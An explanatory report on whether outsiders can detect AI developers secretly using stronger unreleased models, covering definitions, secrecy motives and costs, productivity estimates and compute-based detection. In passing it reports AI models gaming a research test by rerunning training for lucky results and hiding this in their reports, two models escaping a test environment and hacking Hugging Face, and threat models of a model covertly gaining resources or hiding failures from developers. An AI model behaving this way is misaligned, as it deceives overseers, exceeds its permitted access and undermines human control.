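# Can outsiders detect an AI developer secretly using highly capable AI for its own research?

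## What is secret internal use, and how much is already hidden?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large general-purpose AI models and sell access to some of them. Before a model goes on sale, and sometimes instead of selling it, the developer's staff use it to write code, run experiments, generate training data for the next model and test that next model for safety. AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing AI research and engineering work that people did before, therefore begins inside the companies. Outsiders see only the products and whatever the companies choose or have to publish, which may not be enough for them to notice a developer using a much stronger model than it admits to.

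Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can also use the model. Two published definitions are narrower, and they disagree about released models. One of them, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, covers only systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Anthropic's staff got one model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 24 February 2026, and a group of cybersecurity partners also had access by early April (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Under the Apollo definition, the model's internal deployment ended when the first partner got access, even though staff kept using it as before.

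Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop the exclusivity condition for this reason. They count any model, released or not, that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company. These tasks are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the systems used for development and deployment. The definition misses unreleased models that do only other work. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news report, describes an Anthropic mathematician using an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Number theory is not a privileged task, so that use alone would not bring the model under the definition, however capable it shows the model to be.

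Neither definition covers a finished model that nobody is running. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from a non-profit that tests AI systems, argues that even storing such a model is risky because somebody could steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### Existence, capability and extent

Internal use is undisclosed when the developer has not told the relevant outsiders that a model is deployed internally, how capable it is, or how much it is used. A developer can hide one of these while disclosing others. For example, it might announce a model and publish its scores but not say how much research the model does. Or it might accurately describe how heavily its staff rely on last year's model but not mention the newer one.

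A model that Anthropic calls "Model 2" shows how far apart the three can lie. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had disclosed the model in its periodic risk report and had no plans to release it. So its existence is public. (Existence is itself a slightly slippery thing to disclose: Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it never means to release, and nobody expects an announcement for each.)

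Model 2's capability is partly public. The risk report called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, contrasts two results. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's strongest model with outside users. He guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give a research tool a full set of general skills. If he is right, a developer that wanted to play down such a model could publish only the index without saying anything false. Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests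 no longer registered increases in capability, and even full disclosure would not give outsiders measurements that the company itself lacks.

The only public description of how much Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 is that they use them "heavily" for coding, agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself) and data generation. That word could describe a company using Model 2 as a convenience for programmers or as the main author of its successor. Charnock and colleagues suggest more informative measures, such as the share of the company's internal inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them) that goes to such models, how long the models work without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

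### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is anyone without routine access to the developer's systems. That takes in people with very different views of the company.

| Outsider | Can normally see | Cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Products, published safety documents, the press | Unreleased models, unless the developer announces them |
| Rivals | The same, plus what they pick up from recruits and shared suppliers | Internal test scores and research plans |
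| Investors | Accounts and spending plans; large backers may get briefings | How computing capacity divides between research and customers |
| Regulators | Whatever reports the law requires | Most of the evidence behind those reports |
| Intelligence agencies | Satellite images, intercepted messages, human sources | Hard to say, since they seldom publish what they know |
| Invited auditors | Documents, answers from staff, sometimes the models | Anything the developer leaves out of the invitation |

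The last row is important because auditors see far more than the public does. When METR, a reviewer Anthropic had chosen, examined the company's February 2026 claims about automated research, Anthropic gave it unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists, among other things, an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's own monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions in a staff survey on model use. METR had also read five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised the redacted text to some external reviewers, whom it also chose, and asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

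Governments can also get early access to models. In the autumn of 2026, Google voluntarily gave the US government access to a new model before its general release, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A model can therefore be secret from some outsiders but not others, so a claim that a developer is "hiding" something is incomplete unless it specifies from whom.

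### The ordinary gap

It is standard practice for developers to use a model internally before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that this period lasted months for each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say that developers spend "weeks or months" on safety testing, evaluation and revision before release. The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or in capability, between a developer's best internal model and its best released one.

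It is not new. By OpenAI's account GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and customers got it in March 2023, about seven months later.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview in secret for six weeks, then openly restricted access to it for about two months. It put an early version through a 24-hour internal review and opened it to staff on 24 February 2026, and the public learned of it on 7 April. From then on, people could read a long document on the model's abilities, but most could not use it, because Anthropic judged its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for general release. At the end of May, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported, the company said that better safeguards would soon let it sell models of that class to everyone. By June it had released one new model in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude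 Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the version for a few trusted partners, with those safeguards lifted.

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. On 30 September 2026 it said it would withhold the model from the public for now and give it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, though its announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), already described the model as "rolling out soon". Thirteen days later Kavukcuoglu announced that it was available to everyone. That interval does not show how long Google's researchers had been using Argon before the end of September, which is what matters for secret use. In 2025 OpenAI similarly announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then withheld the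 model for months.

So delay is concealment only when the developer withholds information that a law or its own promise requires it to disclose, or when it gives an account that the missing facts would contradict. This can be hard to judge even when the exact dates are known. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, called for a public discussion within 30 days of certain internal deployments. Forty-two days passed between 24 February and 7 April, and the post concludes that the company "probably" failed to meet this requirement. However, Anthropic's system card describes the duty as arising when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and on that reading internal use alone does not trigger it. Outsiders could dispute this only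 because Anthropic had volunteered the February date.

The length of the gap in weeks also understates what it hides if progress speeds up. Suppose a developer always holds its models for three months. At the old pace of research the public is three months behind. If AI help makes progress at that developer three times as fast, the same three months cover what used to take nine, and nothing in the release calendar has changed. (Whether anyone has measured a speed-up of that sort is a separate matter.)

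### False alarms

Honest developers also delay releases and hold back models, so many apparent signs of secret use will be false alarms. The usual measure of how strong a sign is as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the developer is hiding something than if it is not.

As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 developers secretly use a much stronger model than they admit to, and that a possible sign of this is a flagship release that slips by three months. Releases slip at 6 of the 10 developers that hide a model (60%) and at 27 of the 90 that don't (30%), so the likelihood ratio is 2. Of the 33 developers with late releases, 6 are secretly using a stronger model and 27 are false alarms. A late release alone therefore raises the chance of secret use from 10% to about 18%.

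Suppose the sign is not a late release but an authentic internal memo describing a model the company has denied having. Such a memo surfaces at 3 of the 10 companies that hide secret use, and seems to surface at 1 of the 90 that do not, because a journalist has misread a document. This sign misses most of the companies that hide secret use, but its likelihood ratio is 27, and an outsider who sees it should put the chance of secret use at 3 in 4. A sign's strength depends mostly on how rarely honest companies produce it.

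The calculation also depends on what "hiding" means. If it only means that a developer has a better model internally than it has released, the starting figure is close to 100% rather than 10%, and there is little left to detect.

### The position in late 2026

In that loose sense, secret internal use is already happening. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release, and that staff were arguing over whether to reserve future models for internal deployment or stop training new ones. Neither company denied the gap in the replies Mills reports. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company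 is responsible for how it uses models itself.

Public evidence also supports the claim, which matters because unnamed employees who are worried about safety are not neutral witnesses and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. The Riemann proof came from an unreleased Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and one of them was unreleased at the time. These cases show that the unreleased models are strong at mathematics and hacking, but not how good they are at AI research.

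It is also unclear how the November account fits with the August one, in which Anthropic's best internal model was a moderate improvement on Mythos 5. The companies may have trained something much better in three months, or the two descriptions may reflect different standards for similar models. Outsiders cannot tell which. It is common knowledge that a gap exists, but its size is uncertain, as is how much of the developers' research the unreleased models are doing.

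Secret internal use matters even to people who will never use these models. Stix and colleagues single out two dangers. The first is losing control of a model that covertly pursues its own goals. If it were set to work on AI research, it could gain access and resources and shape its successors before anybody noticed. The second is that a company whose secret research runs far ahead could accumulate economic and political power without any check from democratic institutions. METR adds that laboratories that develop models in secret and announce them only on release expose the public to risks it has had no chance to weigh or refuse.

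People disagree about what this means for release policy. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that using models internally while withholding them from the public can make things worse, because it widens the gap between internal and public models, concentrates capability in a few hands and leaves society less time to react. Its author would have released Mythos soon after training, and thinks that models close to automating AI research should ideally go to the public before the developer uses them for that research. The post concedes that rivals and misusers would then get the same research tool. Telling outsiders about a model has much smaller drawbacks than giving it to them, but it still has some, because METR grants that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret offers some protection against thieves.

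## Why would a developer hide it, and what would hiding cost?

A developer might keep a strong model secret to avoid spurring on rivals as well as to protect it from theft. Announcing it would show rivals that a model can speed up AI research, which may persuade them or their funders to spend more on catching up. A foreign government that stole the model could immediately use it for research and close most of the gap.

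A developer's own government could push it towards secrecy in two opposite ways. The company may hide its work from officials because it fears they would nationalise it, or make it slow down after a public panic. Or officials may want the developer to work as secretly as a weapons laboratory, because they believe that the first country to build AI well beyond human ability will have a decisive military advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects officials to know about the secret project. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, he argues that even company leaders with bad intentions would want the President on their side. (AGI here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) He reasons that a President who first heard of the project from a whistleblower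 might shut it down, but one who already knew about it would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

Developers may also come to need customers less. A company that depends on selling access to its models loses revenue every month it withholds its best one. But if that model can do much of the work of building the next one, the company can use its chips for that instead of serving customers. It might then sell an older model that is cheaper to run and keep the best for itself.

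These motives call for hiding different things from different people.

| Motive | Who must not know | What the developer would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of rivals | Rivals, and so the public | Capability, and how much research the model does |
| Preventing theft | Foreign states | Ideally the model's existence |
| Avoiding regulation or nationalisation | The home government and the public | Capability and extent of use |
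| Obeying a government that wants secrecy | Everyone except chosen officials | Existence, capability and extent |
| Having little need of customers | Nobody in particular | Nothing, since the model can simply go unsold |

The last row is a reason to withhold a model but not to hide it, as Anthropic's openness about Model 2 showed.

### Reasons to tell

Hiding a model would make it harder to raise money, because investors look at revenue and user numbers, and a secret model produces neither. A developer could brief its largest backers in confidence, and investors sometimes wait a long time for a return. Chevron and its partners, for example, committed tens of billions of dollars to the Gorgon gas project in Australia years before it sold any gas. But AI companies raise money repeatedly and from a growing number of people, all of whom would have to keep the secret.

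Openness can also help a developer recruit. Willison (2024) quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that sharing everything was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He thus expected the recruitment benefit to be temporary, and it would end sooner if AI systems took over work that a company would otherwise hire people to do.

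Customers also find faults that internal testers miss, and their conversations can be useful for training. Kokotajlo concedes that AGI would be difficult to conceal if building it required learning from millions of customer interactions, but he does not expect such learning to be necessary.

Finally, hiding could weaken a developer's reputation, both for honesty and for being ahead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems "are driving research progress, inside of frontier labs", and published figures on how the company's own researchers use AI agents. It also announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These disclosures are also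 good advertising. So fear of provoking rivals does not currently stop a leading developer from boasting about how much its research depends on AI, though it might if the figures became much larger.

### The safety argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo objects to secret development mainly because too few people would be checking the work. He expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the newest systems trustworthy and checking whether they are, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. He compares these people with the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, but expects arguments about AI to rely less on calculation and more on speculation than the physicists' did. He worries most about failures in which a system tries to stop its developers from noticing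 that anything is wrong, and thinks hurried, largely automated development would produce at least a few of them.

He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the developer's safety case (its argument that the system is not dangerous). He wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and outside scientists to be able to study them, but he doesn't want companies to publish their models' weights.

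He used to think that openness would start a race which the least careful company would win. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison is weaker for commercial rivals, because American AI companies presumably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. A competitor could therefore learn a good deal from an announcement even if Beijing learned nothing. A developer may also give the argument less weight than it deserves, because most of the harm from a badly checked system would fall on people outside the company.

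### What a developer gains from the model

None of this matters much unless the model is useful in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains the most detailed figures from inside a developer. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI.

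The gains are even larger on narrow tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Deciding what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge their suggestions. It judged Mythos Preview's next step better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

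Anthropic itself says that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate the actual gain. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is code multiplied by everything else, each raised to the power of its share of working time before AI. If coding took half the time and only coding has sped up, eight times the code gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times the research output. But AI-written code may be wordier. If it takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a more detailed version of his model gives between 1.84 and 2.08 times the output. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

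Research speeds up by less than output per researcher does, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing capacity to the power 0.45. With the same chips, researchers who each produce 2.83 times as much would make progress 1.77 times as fast. This is one way to reconcile the dramatic figures on code with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

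Workers outside Anthropic report smaller gains from AI, and even their estimates are probably too high. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. Their median estimates were that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on which of three ways the question was asked, and their speed on tasks by a factor of 3.

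One reason to distrust self-reports is the gap between speed and value. Somebody who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may have saved a day on something they never thought worth a day. People are also bad at imagining how long their work would have taken without AI. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those were older tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may well still misjudge their speed. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR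 emailed replied.

Other methods have not settled the question. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven of its technical staff working with a coding agent. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and METR regards them as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Randomised trials would be better, but so many programmers now refuse to work without AI that METR has struggled to run them. METR (2026) suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

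Spending is harder to exaggerate than productivity. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents (Fortune, 2026), or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A company that spends this much on agents presumably thinks it gets something in return, although an agent-workday may be worth much less than a person's, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures.

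The best public evidence on whether AI can replace researchers, rather than help them, is a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which two models had to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of time on specialised AI chips for experiments.

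GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. The method also seemed to borrow from older ones. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their methods look better, and they hid this or barely mentioned it in their reports. Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper still fell short, so carrying out the research was difficult, as well as coming up with the ideas.

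Epoch tested public models on a single task, and a developer's hidden model might do better. The test is still evidence against the idea that the public models of autumn 2026 could already run a laboratory by themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warned that the usual tests cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. These findings may soon be out of date. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were improving and also becoming harder to measure.

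These productivity figures are also hard to apply to secret use because they compare work with AI to work without it. A developer that hides its best model can still use its public ones openly, so it gains only the hidden model's improvement over those. If the public model doubles a researcher's output and the hidden one triples it, the hidden model's contribution is a factor of 1.5. Nobody has published a measurement of that improvement.

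### How much speed secrecy costs

A developer can hide some things with almost no sacrifice. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and a developer that trusts its employees to keep quiet for that long doesn't have to slow them down at all. Hiding how much research a model does is even easier, because the company only has to avoid publishing the figure. Hiding the model from most of the company's own staff would be a much greater burden.

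Suppose that only a share *a* of the company's research may use the hidden model, that the model multiplies the pace of this research by *S*, and that secrecy wastes a fraction *c* of the gain. Waste might come from two teams doing the same experiment without knowing it, or from people waiting for permission to see a result. If the different pieces of research can go on in parallel, and the company's pace without the hidden model is 1, its total pace is

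1 + *a*(*S* − 1)(1 − *c*).

The table uses invented inputs with *S* = 3. In the last column, research steps must happen one after another, which changes the sum, as explained below.

| How the developer uses the model | *a* | *c* | Pace if work is parallel | Pace if work is serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly, for all research | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Secretly, with a small human team | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
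| Secretly, with a mostly AI workforce | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.62 | 2.37 |

A project that used to take a year would take four months if the developer used the AI openly. If the developer used it secretly and the work could be done in parallel, the project would take about eight months with a small human team and a little over four and a half with a mostly AI workforce. Most of the human team's delay comes from secrecy keeping the AI out of 70% of the company's research, which would continue at the old pace even if the team wasted nothing.

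When each step has to wait for the one before it, the slow steps limit the overall speed-up, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The total time, as a fraction of the original, is the unassisted share, 1 − *a*, plus the assisted share, *a*, divided by its speed-up after waste, 1 + (*S* − 1)(1 − *c*). For the small human team that is 0.7 + 0.3/2.6, or about 0.82, which gives a pace of 1.23.

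The difference is much larger with a stronger model. At *S* = 10, the human team reaches a pace of 3.16 if work is parallel but only 1.36 if it is serial, while the mostly AI workforce reaches 8.29 and 5.03 respectively. With serial work, the human team could never exceed 1.43, however good the model, because 70% of the steps would take as long as before. Real research mixes the two, since a laboratory can try many ideas at once but must finish a training run before it can study the result.

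If the hidden model is only 1.5 times as useful as the public one, restricting it to a small human team gives a pace of 1.12 in the parallel case, compared with 1.5 if everyone at the company can use it. Few companies would accept that slower pace to keep the model secret from their own programmers. Strict secrecy starts to look attractive when the hidden model is far better than the public one, or when AI can do most of the secret team's work.

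### What wartime secrecy cost

The value of *c* is the least certain part of this. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an extreme case of compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information needed for their task. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called this "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*. Most of the project's factory workers did not know what they were making.

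In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described taking over a group of young technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. If secrecy accounted for the whole ninefold difference in speed, a *c* of 0.2 would be far too low. But this is a single anecdote from a man who liked a good story, and the group also learned to run several problems through the machines at once. The project's leaders knew that secrecy hindered some kinds of work. Groves accepted much freer discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos than elsewhere, so the strictest limits were on communication with people outside the laboratory.

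The statistical evidence is better for a different kind of secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, and applicants who disclosed their inventions risked prison. It lifted most of the orders at the end of November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the sudden end of the policy to study its effects. He excluded the Manhattan Project's own patents, most of which stayed secret.

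Firms with a high share of secret patent applications became less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Secrecy also blocked sales. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of the terms from secret patents, but about 10% of those from patents that the patent office had never considered for secrecy.

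To measure how secrecy affected later inventions, Gross compared patents filed in 1940, which could stay secret for five years, with patents filed in 1945, which were secret for only months. Among firms without research contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was about 13 percentage points more likely than one from 1940 to be cited by later patents, after allowing for the same difference among non-secret patents. Longer secrecy seems to have prevented some follow-on inventions. He found no such effect among government research contractors, perhaps partly because they could ask permission to show secret inventions to trusted suppliers.

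An AI developer with a secret model resembles the contractors more than the small firms. It chooses the secrecy, it can use the invention itself, and it decides whom to tell. Gross's results therefore suggest that the developer's larger loss would be in sales, and that much of the remaining harm would fall on outsiders who cannot build on the work. They do not imply that secrecy would ruin its research. Gross notes that large incumbents may even benefit if secrecy holds back their competitors. The secrecy orders also mostly worked, at least in keeping the inventions out of print. New technical words from secret patents did not become unusually common in books until 1945, when the orders ended. This evidence would not reveal foreign spying, since spies would not have published what they learned.

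### Would AI workers make secrecy cheap?

The most important claim for the future is that AI workers would make secrecy much less of a burden. Kokotajlo expects AI to let research go ahead with fewer people than earlier secret projects needed, such as Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine. A company can also control AI workers in ways that would make human researchers resign. It can confine the AIs to its own computers, read everything they write, question them as often as it likes and erase their memories afterwards. AI assistants could also help the remaining humans work in separate compartments by passing each person only the facts they need.

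In the formula, AI workers raise *a* by taking over tasks that would otherwise need staff outside the secret team. They lower *c* because thousands of copies can share everything with each other within the secret project. Anthropic has described something similar on a small scale. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one reliably, and let them propose experiments, run them and share the findings. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the possible improvement in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Only a handful of people would have needed to know about such a project. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

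Somebody also has to check the AI's work. In Epoch's test, the models' reports were misleading enough that a human would have had to review all the work. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which can draw on its whole engineering staff, while a secret project would have only a few dozen people. If checking and decisions left 70% of the work to AI instead of 90%, the serial pace in the example would fall from 2.37 to 1.82. Better models may need less checking, but the developer would depend on that most when the fewest people were looking for mistakes.

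Sceptics also doubt that a company could reorganise itself in this way. Its leaders care about what employees want, and moving hundreds of researchers off the most important project would cause resentment and questions. This seems right about a sudden change and less convincing about a gradual one. OpenAI's researchers changed their daily work substantially within a year without any secret plan. A developer could leave most of its staff where they were, working with the public model, and give a small team a growing share of the chips. (Fewer people in the know also means fewer who might talk, though the risk need not shrink in proportion.)

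Competition is a more serious objection. Cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, and rivals are often only months behind, so a hidden lead may be worth less than it looks. If a competitor releases something similar, the developer will have given up sales to protect a secret that has lost its value. But AI research may be the one use where a small advantage compounds, since each improvement helps produce the next. Whether it does depends on how fast the returns diminish, and the evidence so far is inconclusive.

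AI workers don't replace the revenue a developer loses by not selling the model. Revenue pays for chips, and by Greenblatt's rule of thumb chips matter almost as much as labour. With the same chips, the parallel paces of 3 for open use and 2.62 for a secret AI workforce become overall research speeds of 1.83 and 1.70, so secrecy slows research by only about 7%. If lost sales then left the developer with 20% less computing capacity, the secret project's speed would fall to about 1.54. Selling an older model would reduce the loss, and so would moving chips from customers to research. The developer has usually already bought or rented its chips for the next few months, so lost sales would not reduce its computing capacity until later. A company with a capable AI workforce could therefore lose little from a few months of secrecy, but it would lose much more over several years unless a government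 paid for the project.

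## Can chips, power and spending reveal it?

An AI workforce needs chips, large data centres to house them, a lot of electricity and the money to pay for it all. Satellites can see the data centres even if a developer's staff keep quiet. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about how much computing capacity the leading developers have, but far less about how they use it.

### What is visible from outside

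Satellite images show a data centre being built, and later its cooling equipment and substation. Applications to connect to the grid and permits for backup generators often include how much power a site will need. Analysts can use this figure to estimate how many chips are inside. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains the methods behind the best public estimates, covers Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. The main campus, in Indiana, had over 600 megawatts of computing equipment in late 2025. Each Amazon Trainium2 chip uses about 871 watts, including its share of the server's power, so the campus held about 700,000 of them.

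Some chips are faster than others, so Epoch AI converts them all to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many simple calculations per second. By this measure, the Indiana campus was equivalent to about 470,000 H100s.

An image of a data centre doesn't show whose work the chips are doing. Epoch AI attributes the Indiana campus to Anthropic because the press has widely reported the arrangement, and it is less sure about a similar Amazon site in Mississippi. Aerial images can expose a false statement about power. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center used thermal images to show that 33 gas turbines were running at Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, after the city's mayor had said that only 15 were on. But a year later Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't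 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and aerial images would not have shown the change of tenant.

Developers also build data centres long before they use them. A developer that expects more customers in two years orders the same building as one planning a secret project. Either can later move chips from serving customers to running internal agents by changing the software, which requires no deliveries or construction that outsiders could photograph.

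Chip sales reveal even less about individual developers. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI doesn't know how many were running. If chips take three months to get from sale to operation, about 16 million were running, and if they take six months, about 12 million were. The difference is more than twice OpenAI's entire fleet. The sales figures are also partly guesses, since they rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains. Most of the chips go to cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly everything they used.

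### How much capacity the developers have

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the others' capacity from spending reports, evidence about particular data centres and, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), some guesswork. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, with ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

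| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Range relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | −28% to +25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | −36% to +61% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | −29% to +44% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | −39% to +64% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | −10% to +14% |

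SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were at two well-studied sites in Memphis. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders have to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and other uses, such as choosing advertisements or, at Google, renting them to other firms.

Even OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts is ambiguous. Epoch AI thinks it probably refers to computing equipment alone. If it also includes cooling and other overheads, the fleet was much smaller than Epoch AI estimated, at just over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI checked its estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the likely price of chips. This gave 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the same check gave a figure about 30% higher than the estimate from power.

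The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips, or the two companies may count differently. Anyone looking for hidden use in these numbers would have to distinguish it from ordinary discrepancies of this size.

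The estimates are also a year old, and the fleets have grown much larger since. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

### Residual compute

An outsider with a decent estimate of a developer's computing capacity can subtract the compute used by the developer's known activities. The remainder is the developer's residual compute, and a large one might mean that the developer is running a hidden model.

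The outsider estimates the developer's total computing capacity, then subtracts estimates of how much is used for customer inference and for known training runs and experiments. The inference estimate might come from multiplying the amount of text the developer sells by the computing needed per unit of text. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares.

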